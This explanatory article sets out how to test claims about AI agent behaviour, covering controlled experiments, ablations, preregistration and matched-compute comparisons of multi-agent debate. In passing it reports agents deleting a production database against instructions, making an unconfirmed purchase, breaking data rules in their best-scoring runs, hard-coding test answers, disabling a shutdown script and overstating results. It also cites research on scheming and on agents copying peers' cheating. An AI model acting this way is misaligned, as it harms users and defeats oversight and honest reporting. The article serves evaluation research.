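# Testing developers' claims about how AI agents behave: how to run the experiments, and which claims survive

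## Behavioural claims about agents and why a demonstration does not settle them

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools that act on a computer or on the world. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to fix a bug opens files, edits code, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it treats the work as finished or reaches a limit. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary desktop programs.

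The model is only part of an agent. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Other software, called the harness, has to give it instructions, carry out the commands it writes, return the results, shorten the history when it grows too long and end the session. Some researchers call this software a scaffold. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula agent = model + harness and lists what a harness contains: prompts, tools and their descriptions, the logic that starts further agents or passes work between them, and automatic checks.

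The same model can score differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the model Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark (a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a commercial harness. It is less clear how much of such a gap the harness causes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard programming tasks. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness altered the same share.

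A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, with everything it did recorded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a run a trial and its record a transcript. It recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from one trial to the next.

### The claims, and who depends on them

A behavioural claim is a statement about what an agent does, how often, or why, rather than how it is built. "The agent keeps a file of past mistakes" describes how the agent is built, and anyone with access to the code can check it by reading. "The agent makes fewer mistakes because it keeps that file" is a behavioural claim, which reading the code can't establish. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) defines behaviour as the pattern of action that arises when an agent and an environment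 interact, so checking a behavioural claim requires running the agent in an environment and observing what it does.

Such claims come in several kinds, and each calls for a somewhat different test:

- A component helps. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a gain of 2.4 percentage points for its own harness over Claude Code, with the same model in both.
- Several agents beat one. A developer divides a programming job among a planner, a writer and a checker, and says that the team produces better software than a single agent would.
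- The agent works unaided. Anthropic reports that a harness with three agents produced complete applications over autonomous sessions lasting several hours.
- The agent will not misbehave. A company promises that its agent never deletes a customer's data without permission.
- The agent has a drive of its own. An observer sees an agent disable the script that would have switched it off, and concludes that it wants to keep running.

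Laboratories make these claims when they release a model, and product companies when they sell something built on one. Developers of open-source frameworks make them about their designs, and researchers about agents in general. Most of the people who rely on the claims work elsewhere. They include engineers choosing a tool, managers deciding whether a human must still approve each refund, and officials deciding what to permit. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a reported improvement of 3% might justify adopting a new model or a deployment that affects millions of users. Mistakes in such decisions have had consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recalls that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds a business's live data, despite instructions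 forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### What a demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that a behaviour is possible. If people doubt that any agent can build a working web shop overnight, one genuine recording is enough to prove them wrong, provided that the shop works and nobody helped off camera. Sometimes a user needs only one success. For example, if a program can check the answer, the user can let the agent try ten times and keep whichever attempt passes.

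A single run can also refute a claim. The deleted database is enough to refute the claim that Replit's assistant never disobeyed an instruction, though a hundred obedient runs would not have proved it. But most behavioural claims are about more than whether something can happen. They are about whether it happens usually, never, more often than before, or for a particular reason. Anthropic's guide separates the question "Can we do this at all?" from "Can we still do this reliably?", and a recording of one success bears only on the first.

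The same agent can give different results on the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six pairings of model and harness ten times each, at two settings, on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Between the best and worst of ten identical repeats, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model pick the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Tiny differences in computation lead to a different word, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then takes a different approach. Results vary more on individual tasks than in the overall share solved. One pairing solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

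Agents differ in how much their results vary between runs. On tasks drawn from scientific software, *ScienceIDE* (2026) found that 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. A Gemini model's outcome changed on 33 of 85 tasks, while OpenAI's Astra changed on only eight. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on a set of 50 desktop tasks, and it averaged 90.8% with a spread of just 1.8 points. A viewer cannot tell from one recording how consistent an agent is.

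Developers also choose which runs to show, and they leave failed runs out of launch videos. An agent that succeeds on one run in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people delegate to agents with tools, reports results for three attempts at each task. The average success rate was 49.2%, but agents succeeded at least once on 65.6% of tasks and every time on 32.9%. If a developer showed only the best of three runs for each task, viewers would see the agent succeed on 65.6% of tasks.

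The highest-scoring run may also be one that broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment.

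Even if a developer shows every run and they all go well, the audience does not see what would have happened without the feature being sold. Customer testimonials have the same defect, even when the customers are sincere and describe their own work. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools. On average, they overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). The tools of that period slowed them down by 19%, though METR thinks later ones probably speed programmers up. With any tool, a customer who has done a job once, with the agent, can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

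Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, make the same complaint about agents that diagnose and repair faults in server clusters. They write that published results for these tools come mostly from real incidents, with no comparison against the same system with the agent switched off, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent helped or the incident was easy. They nearly made the same error when letting their own agent consult records of past incidents seemed to bring a gain of 19%, but this was an artefact of which incidents entered the comparison. In a test with a proper "off" condition, the pooled gain was 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 60.

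### A controlled experiment

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter sets up two or more conditions that differ in one respect, assigns cases to them at random, and measures the same outcome in each. Each condition is called an arm.

In an invented example, a company sells an agent that books hotels and claims that a new component, a budget reminder, keeps the agent within the traveller's limit. An experimenter collects 200 booking requests and randomly assigns 100 to each of two arms. The harness includes the reminder in only one arm, while the model, the tools and the rest of the harness are the same in both. After each run, a program checks whether the hotel's booking system contains a reservation that fits the request and the budget, and records the result. The agent succeeds on 81 of the 100 requests with the reminder and 64 of the 100 without it.

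The arm without the reminder shows that most, but not all, of the successes would have happened anyway. The company could cut a persuasive film from any of the 64 successes in that arm, even though the component played no part in them. The relevant figure for the claim is the 17 percentage points that the reminder added, rather than the 81% success rate with it.

Random assignment prevents one arm from systematically receiving easier requests. If the company had compared customers who switched the reminder on with those who did not, it might have been comparing careful planners with people making rushed bookings in August. Random assignment guards against that difference, and against differences nobody has thought of, because none of them can affect which arm a request goes to.

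Because the experimenter fixes the measured outcome in advance, the definition of success cannot shift with the results. The program checks the booking system, so the agent's closing message is not used as evidence. Nobody can report only the best run, since all 200 count.

Random assignment can still put more easy requests in one arm by chance. If the reminder did nothing, a gap of 17 points or more between arms of 100 requests would occur in roughly one in a hundred such experiments. Eight successes against six, in arms of ten, would be very weak evidence that the reminder works.

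Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but only for the cases that enter it. METR (2026) repeated its study in late 2025, again assigning each task at random to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and found that 30% to 50% of the programmers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other programmers declined to take part. The two groups of tasks were still comparable, but both lacked the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

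### Why a score is not enough

An experiment of this form can measure anything, but most evaluations of agents measure only whether the task got done. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that this leaves out what many claims are about. They start from equifinality, a term from the behavioural sciences which means that different behaviour can lead to the same result. For example, two agents asked to fix a bug may both produce a program that passes all its tests, one by finding the underlying fault and the other by writing in the expected answers for the cases the tests cover. Two customer-service agents may both earn a "satisfied" rating, one by working through each complaint and the other by immediately refunding everybody.

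They state the point formally. Let π_A and π_B be the policies of two agents, where a policy determines an agent's actions in each situation. Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as honesty or robustness. If M(π_A) = M(π_B) while φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement B of the agents' actions, which differs whenever φ differs. This definition is demanding because B must separate every pair of agents that differ in φ, and in practice B can only be estimated from a limited number of runs. A behavioural test therefore needs arms and repetition as much as a performance test does.

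Cherep and colleagues call reading some transcripts before release good practice but insufficient, because small samples are unreliable and readers tend to find what they expect. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, so an engineer who read five at random would have had about an 85% chance of seeing none of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the ten by tracing the use of data in every program that the agents delivered.

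There is also an argument for keeping the current practice, since competition on scores has driven much of the progress in machine learning. Cherep and colleagues accept this and do not want to replace such scores, which work well when they identify the property of interest. A score plainly does so when the claim is that an agent solves more tasks than its predecessor, but usually not when the claim is about obedience or motive.

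In an earlier behavioural test by some of the same researchers, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between two similar products in an online shop. Software between the agent and the shop added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to the first product, the second or neither, and the researchers randomised the order of the products. They recorded which product the agent put in the cart, over more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Such lines shifted human shoppers' choices by 9.9 percentage points. Agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people to these lines, prices, ratings and the order of the products, with some shifts above 90 points. A test of whether the agent bought something would have counted all those purchases as successes.

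## Restating a claim so that an experiment can refute it

Developers write their claims for customers, and a claim written for customers is usually too loose to test. "The agent learns from its mistakes" leaves open what counts as a mistake, how soon the learning should appear, and what to compare the agent with. An experimenter who settles these points after seeing the results can nearly always find a version of the sentence that fits them. It is safer to settle them first, in this order:

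1. Quote the claim word for word, with its source and date. Every later step narrows it, and readers need the original to judge whether the experiment tests what the developer promised.
2. Name the behaviour in terms that an observer could record. Nobody can record that an agent is "careful", but a program can record whether it asks for confirmation before it deletes a file.
3. Name the comparison. It might be the same agent without the component, an earlier version, a person doing the same job, or a fixed threshold.
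4. Fix the tasks and users that the claim covers, along with the model and the harness.
5. Choose one outcome that will decide the question. If a useless component gets ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent success is about 40%.
6. Write down, as a number, the result that would refute the claim.
7. List two to five rival explanations, meaning other ways in which the expected result could arise if the claim were false. Each needs an arm or a measurement that would expose it.

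*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) automates part of this work for claims in scientific papers. A model fills in a form with the quantities to compare, the cases covered and the rule for deciding. Fixed code then returns a verdict that the claim holds, that the evidence violates it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict matters because a result can fail to confirm a claim without refuting it.

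A claim has to state its scope explicitly. For example, one paper claimed that a new measure predicts how well image classifiers perform on unfamiliar pictures, and does so better than the usual measure on four named datasets. The claim excluded a fifth dataset, where the usual measure was far better, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. A tester who ignored that exclusion would wrongly conclude that the claim was false.

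Of the 243 claims that He and colleagues examined, only 54 were restated in a form that was faithful to the original and linked to usable evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of check. The evidence supported 32 of the 54, conflicted with eight and was inconclusive for 14. In two of the eight conflicts, a published paper's text contradicted its own table, and the papers' authors confirmed both errors.

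A precise restatement can still test something other than the original claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes this problem using terms from a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. A test has construct validity if it measures the property in question, content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of that property, and external validity if its findings carry over to other settings. Counting the notes an agent writes to itself would have poor construct validity as a test of learning, since an agent can write notes and ignore them.

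### One sentence, three experiments

"The agent learns from its mistakes" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment. In the designs below, results refute the claim if they rule out a gain of 5 percentage points or more. That threshold is only an example, and a buyer would set it at the smallest gain worth paying for.

| Meaning of "learns" | Arms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run, fixing an error helps the agent to fix later errors of the same type | Two copies of a run, paused at the later error: one keeps the record of the earlier error and its repair, the other does not | Whether the agent fixes the later error |
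| In later sessions, the agent avoids repeating a mistake on the same task | The agent with its stored lesson, and the same agent without it, with equal numbers of attempts | Whether the agent solves the task in all of three later sessions |
| Lessons from old tasks help with new ones | The agent with its lessons, and the same agent with irrelevant notes of equal length | Whether the agent solves tasks that it has not met before |

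The available evidence that agents learn within a run is suggestive but lacks a control arm. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 without help. When an error followed a repaired one in the same run, agents fixed it 76.0% of the time if it was of the same type as the earlier error and 47.5% of the time if it was of a different type.

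Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that experience helps, but some types of error are easier to fix than others. If an agent has already recovered from typing in the wrong field, that kind of error is evidently fixable, and the agent might well fix the next one with no record of the first. Pausing a run and copying it would rule out this explanation, because both copies would face the same error.

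*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) provides a proper comparison for later sessions. Its agent reviews each failed run, writes up to 24 short practice examples for itself and uses them to train a small add-on to the model, which it stores for reuse. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the agent solved 38.8% at the first attempt and 55.8% once it could repair its failures.

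That gain of 17.0 points comes from comparing one attempt by the unmodified agent with several by the repaired one. When the unmodified agent had three attempts and any success counted, its score rose by 10.9 points without any lessons. With six attempts, it matched the repaired agent's score. The repaired agent needed fewer attempts, an average of 2.10 per task, but writing the lessons and training the add-ons also took computing time.

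To test whether the lessons lasted, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed, drawn from three benchmarks. They presented each task three more times, allowing up to two full attempts each time, whether the agent used its lessons or simply retried. The agent solved 35 tasks (18.9%) on all three occasions with its lessons and 18 (9.7%) by retrying. Of the 17 extra successes, 13 were on GAIA, while on a set of command-line tasks the agent solved seven all three times with its lessons and six without. So the agent learned from some mistakes, but even with its lessons it failed at least once more on about four in five of the tasks.

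The same researchers also tested new tasks by storing lessons from 28 failures on GAIA's easier questions and applying them to 86 harder ones. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a plain second attempt reached only 43%. The effect of stored lessons can reverse with a different model, though, so a claim that an agent learns is incomplete without the model's name. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested ExpeL, a method that distils rules from past runs, on simulated household tasks. Compared with a standard agent without such rules, ExpeL raised success from 70.4% to 88.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Next but lowered it from 29.3% to 7.2% with Llama-4-Scout.

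All of these tests treat a failed run as a mistake, but a good decision can fail through bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models the record of a run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with both tools' full track records in view. The fresh session chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note. The effect was much weaker when the record stated that failures were independent. A test that counts any change in behaviour after a failure as learning would pass these agents even though their decisions got worse.

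### Three levels of evidence

The word "from" makes the claim causal, because the mistakes have to be the reason for the improvement. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) propose three levels for matching the wording of such claims to the evidence. They write about research on whether models deceive, scheme or resist shutdown, but the levels fit any claim about behaviour.

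Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting, as measured by a given scoring method. The scoring method should be reported with the rate because it can change the rate. In one check, the rate for identical answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the model judge and the cut-off. For the learning agent, behavioural evidence would be a count of repeated mistakes.

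Functional evidence shows what effect the behaviour has in realistic use. For example, a study might find that customers spend less time correcting the agent. The effect has to appear consistently across reasonable changes of prompt, user and setting. If it is an effect on people, the researchers normally have to check it with people.

Causal evidence explains why the behaviour happens, and it requires both an intervention, such as removing the supposed cause, and tests of rival explanations. Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in several models that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing, but their scores on general tests stayed about the same. For the learning agent, the intervention would be to remove its stored lessons.

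A study need not work through the levels in order, and it can establish a narrow cause without showing any wider effect. But if a claim's wording implies an intention or a mechanism and the study has no causal evidence, Gupta and colleagues say readers should treat the claim as unsupported and downgrade it to what the evidence establishes. Under this rule, Duan and colleagues can still say that "agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type", but not that they did so "because experience helped them".

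An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how a rival explanation can weaken a causal claim. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a model judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A similar rate after training on insecure code would therefore be poor evidence that the insecure code caused the misaligned answers.

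Critics can object that precautions cannot wait for evidence this strong. Acting early makes sense if missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, and the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries benefited for years from calls for more research. The risks in question are also new and hard to measure, so a high standard of evidence would exclude the warnings that matter most.

Gupta and colleagues reply that their levels govern how researchers describe evidence and do not set a bar for action. They say behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but cannot justify presenting an uncertain finding as settled, which wastes limited safety resources and damages the field's credibility. The reply is convincing about wording, but it leaves part of the dispute open. The paper ties stronger measures, such as restrictions on deployment, to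 functional evidence, and people who fear a catastrophe may want those measures sooner. Gupta and colleagues allow for this by adding that the right threshold also depends on how the harms from the two kinds of error compare, and people disagree about that.

### Preregistration

Restating a claim before an experiment helps only if the experimenter can't quietly change it later. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the experiment by publishing their hypothesis, method and decision rule before they collect the data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials. Psychologists took up the practice after a large project repeated published studies and found that only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

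*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that these experiments need preregistration even more than studies of people or conventional machine-learning benchmarks do. Researchers who study people have many choices to make, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions they can try. Conventional benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test questions and scoring are fixed. Agent experiments are also cheap to rerun, and the researcher is free to choose the model, prompt, settings, retry policy and scoring rule. A researcher can try dozens of versions in an afternoon and report only the one that worked, perhaps without thinking of it as selection, and readers of the published paper can't tell that the others were run.

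Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. On the index she used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring, or pick other versions and report none.

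The simulation shows that a single reported version, or even three that agree, is weak evidence when nobody knows how many others the researcher tried. As Vaccaro stresses, it does not settle whether models are prone to anchoring. The two extremes also do not show how often an honest researcher would go wrong, and some of the spread may reflect real differences between models.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register:

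- the exact model version, its settings and limits, and every prompt verbatim;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, with the confirmatory analyses marked off from the exploratory ones;
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers, and the prompt and version of any model judge;
- every variant in a planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all;
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models the researchers tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

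The pilot history makes it harder to cheat by trying many versions and registering only the one that worked. A result from a registered prompt is weaker evidence if the prompt was the fifteenth one tried and the researcher chose it because it produced the expected pattern. Researchers can still lie about their pilots, but they would then be falsifying a public record. They can adapt a design as they go if they register the rule for adapting it, for example that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

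Some economists doubt that this is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result. Rerunning published code confirms the reported version but doesn't show the versions the researcher abandoned.

Nakayashiki's study of lucky and unlucky outcomes shows that the burden is manageable. Nakayashiki disclosed five pilot runs and how they had changed the design, then deposited 74 files publicly, including the analysis code. The program that launched the experiment would not call any model until it verified the deposit. The full experiment ran once, on 11 models, produced 90,084 answers and cost $543. Nakayashiki also disclosed departing from the plan by producing the first results tables before an independent check of the analysis, which later found no disagreement.

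### When the agent makes the claims

Agents now run studies and report findings themselves, so the same discipline can apply to them. *HydroMind* (Fang, Sun et al., 2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol four open questions about modelling rivers and reservoirs and let it make every research decision. The agent worked on each question once under each of three harnesses: a general coding harness, the same harness with added modelling tools that save the settings and predictions of every model run, and the second harness with a written research procedure added.

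The agent made 84 claims that one model or method was better than, worse than or similar to another. Fang and colleagues recomputed each difference and read the code to check whether it made the comparison the agent described. Under the general harness, 7 of 23 claims (30%) did not hold, compared with 4 of 20 (20%) with the tools and 2 of 41 (5%) with both the tools and the research procedure. In all 13 cases, the agent had presented a difference as real when it was too small to distinguish from random variation.

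The research procedure included an instruction to decide, before seeing the results, how large a difference would count. For one question, the agent wrote that two methods had to differ by at least 0.01 on a standard accuracy score, with statistical significance. It wrote no such criteria under the other two harnesses. Fang and colleagues credit this step with much of the final drop. The two remaining failures support this, since both came from the reservoir question, where the agent's advance criterion covered only whether the water balance added up, not how much better a model had to be.

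However, the experiment cannot isolate that cause. The research procedure also made the agent write a full design document, a record after each round of work and a log of every change, and any of these could have made it more cautious. The mix of claims changed too. No claim failed under any harness on two of the four questions, and those two accounted for 22 of the 41 claims made with the procedure but only 8 of the 20 made with the tools alone. On the other two questions, the failure rate was 4 in 12 with the tools alone and 2 in 19 with the procedure, which is still a large drop but is based on very few failures.

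Fang and colleagues ran each question once in each harness, so they could not measure how much the figures would change on a repeat. They also developed HydroMind themselves and tested it with only one model. To attribute the results to the advance criteria, they would need a fourth arm with the modelling tools and the criteria but none of the other paperwork, and they would need to run every question several times in each arm.

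## Choosing a fair comparison, with the claim that several agents beat one

Fang and colleagues could not credit the advance criteria with the improvement because their arms differed in several respects at once. The same problem can hide in an experiment that looks simpler. In the invented test of a hotel-booking agent, the arm with the budget reminder succeeded more often by 17 percentage points. Perhaps the reminder kept the budget in view, as the company says. But it may only have led the agent to search for longer, or any message at that point might have prompted the agent to check its work. Experimenters rule out such explanations by their choice of comparison:

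| Choice | What the experimenter does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged | The agent would have done as well without the component |
| Placebo arm | Adds something of the same form and size, without the supposed active content | Any extra text or step would have had the same effect |
| Matched budget | Gives both arms the same computing resources | The extra computing produced the gain |
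| Same tasks in both arms | Runs every task under both conditions | One arm had easier tasks |
| Randomised order | Mixes the runs of both arms in a random sequence | The model or a website changed between one arm and the other |
| Manipulation check | Confirms that the component reached the agent in one arm and was absent in the other | The arms did not really differ |

### What each choice can show

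An ablation can be as simple as deleting a project's context file, which holds instructions for agents, and running the agent again. A user can learn from it whether to switch a component on, but not which part of the component matters. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes agents that store memories about their users. With memory switched off, misleading memories no longer affected the agents' answers, but accuracy on a personalisation test fell to 1.0%. The ablation removed useful and misleading memories together, so it could not show which memories were responsible.

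Removing a component usually also shortens the text that the model reads, and that alone can change what the agent does. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments on agents' tools and skills (stored procedures that an agent can load). It reports that the names and descriptions of skills can alter an agent's behaviour even in runs where it never loads one. A placebo arm deals with this problem by putting irrelevant text of the same length in the component's place. For a stored lesson about payment errors, the placebo might be a note about houseplants. Nakayashiki used an irrelevant note this way in the study of lucky and unlucky outcomes.

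Whether the budgets should match depends on the question. A buyer deciding whether to switch on a component at its full cost can compare the agent with and without it, because the extra computing is part of the purchase. A buyer with a fixed sum to spend needs to compare both arms under the same cap. Zhang argues that the experimenter has to set that cap in advance, because the amount each arm uses is itself a result. The two questions can have different answers. Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from an add-on for web agents could disappear once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed version of each page.

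Using the same tasks in both arms also shows which results changed. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) added planning and recovery steps to an agent and reran it on the same 53 research questions. The number of correct answers fell from 29 to 27, and the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the extra steps made no difference to accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. With one run per arm, the experiment is weak evidence that the steps reduced accuracy, and it provides no evidence that they are worth the extra cost.

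As a shortcut, some evaluators compare the tasks on which an agent used a component with those on which it did not. This can mislead because the agent chose when to use the component and may have used it mainly on easy tasks. Zhang describes such a case from a study by Cho and Park. Agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they did not, but on the tasks with retrieval, they did worse than the same agents with skills disabled.

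Randomised order matters because companies can change a hosted model during an experiment. If all the runs of one arm come first, such a change can look like an effect of the component. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, presents TRACE, a program that can run both arms in random order. It starts each run in a fresh folder and keeps the researcher's agent settings out of the experiment. Hagar used it to test whether stored notes about a user affect which news sources an agent cites, in 3,000 trials with six models. The search results were fixed in advance, so the notes could affect only the agent's choice among them. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

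TRACE also records the full text of each request to the model, so a researcher can confirm that the note was in it. This check is useful because a component can reach the harness without reaching the agent. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) recommends it for security tests of agents, along with separate records of which arm a run belonged to and whether the component became active. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from a teammate's chat messages. As a manipulation check, it used whether each agent opened the team chat after the teammate had posted. Agents that never opened it should still count in the main comparison. They may differ from the others in ways that affect cheating, so leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

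### Cooperation or extra computation

Whether several agents beat one depends heavily on the comparison. Debate is a common way to combine agents. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The system then settles on a final answer, often by majority vote. With five agents and two rounds, the model runs ten times. A developer who compares the result with one run of a single agent is testing two changes at once, communication between agents and about ten times as much work.

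Extra runs help even when the agents don't communicate. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer from five independent runs would be right 68% of the time. Real runs of one model tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, taking the most common of several answers, which researchers call self-consistency, is a well-established way to make a model more accurate.

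Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of agent teams to separate these two effects. One of them was by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was 0.670 for a single run and 0.715 for a debate among five agents, an apparent gain of 0.045 from working together. But a vote over five answers, with no debate, had an accuracy of 0.747. The apparent gain can be split up as follows:

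0.715 − 0.670 = (0.747 − 0.670) + (0.715 − 0.747)

Voting among five answers instead of taking one raised the score by about 0.08, and the debate that followed lowered it by about 0.03. The five votes were the debaters' own answers from before the debate, so the system would have scored higher, with less computing, if it had stopped there.

The vote used less computing than the debate and still won, so it rules out a benefit from that debate. If the vote had lost, nobody could have told whether communication or the extra computing made the difference. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this asymmetry into a rule about baselines, meaning the systems without communication that a team has to beat:

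- To support a claim that cooperation helps, the team must beat a baseline that used at least as much of every matched resource.
- To rule the claim out, it is enough that a baseline which used no more did as well or better.

Before seeing the results, the experimenter has to choose which resources to keep equal between the team and the single agent. These may include money, time, the number of independent answers, calls to outside tools, and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Even if the team wins a fair comparison, this shows only that it beat that particular single-agent setup, and a better one may exist.

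A claimed gain needs a larger baseline than the number of agents suggests, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. Let K be the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Let r be the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the question and instructions that it reads. If each agent reads only the other agents' messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as k independent answers, where

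k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls to the model. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' messages, which makes 20 readings. If reading a message takes half as much compute as writing an answer (r = 1/2), those readings use as much compute as ten more answers. A fair comparison is therefore with a vote over 20 answers, rather than five.

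Five of the nine studies reported both a single pass and repeated sampling as baselines. The team beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it was not ahead of repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass were clearly larger than chance variation. The other 70 wins don't prove that cooperation helped, because the repeated sampling may have used less computing than the team. Across the 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the team trailed by an average of 4.2 percentage points and was not ahead in 74%.

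These figures describe the nine studies rather than agent teams in general. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations.

### Equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared a real debate with a placebo. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. In the placebo debate, the agents received messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones, and got 55.0% right, so the content of the messages made little difference to accuracy. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with 29% fewer tokens than the real debate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Debate did make the agents agree more, including on wrong answers. The real debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared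 with 2.4% for five independent answers.

A single agent can also reason for longer when given more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) capped the number of reasoning tokens each system could use before answering. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent could use all the tokens itself, while each of five kinds of team had to divide the same number among its members.

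With allowances from 500 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 1,000 tokens, it averaged 41.8%, compared with 38.8% for debate, the strongest team. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the best team was only 0.3 points. Teams won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

Under the same cap, a team and a single agent may still use different amounts of reasoning. In one analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. This difference would tend to favour the team, so it does not account for how well the single agent did.

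Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. Let I measure how much one quantity reveals about another. A theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages can lose information about the answer, but they can't add any that wasn't already in C. However, the theorem applies to ideal readers, and real models overlook things in long or messy texts, so a team might do better by splitting up the material.

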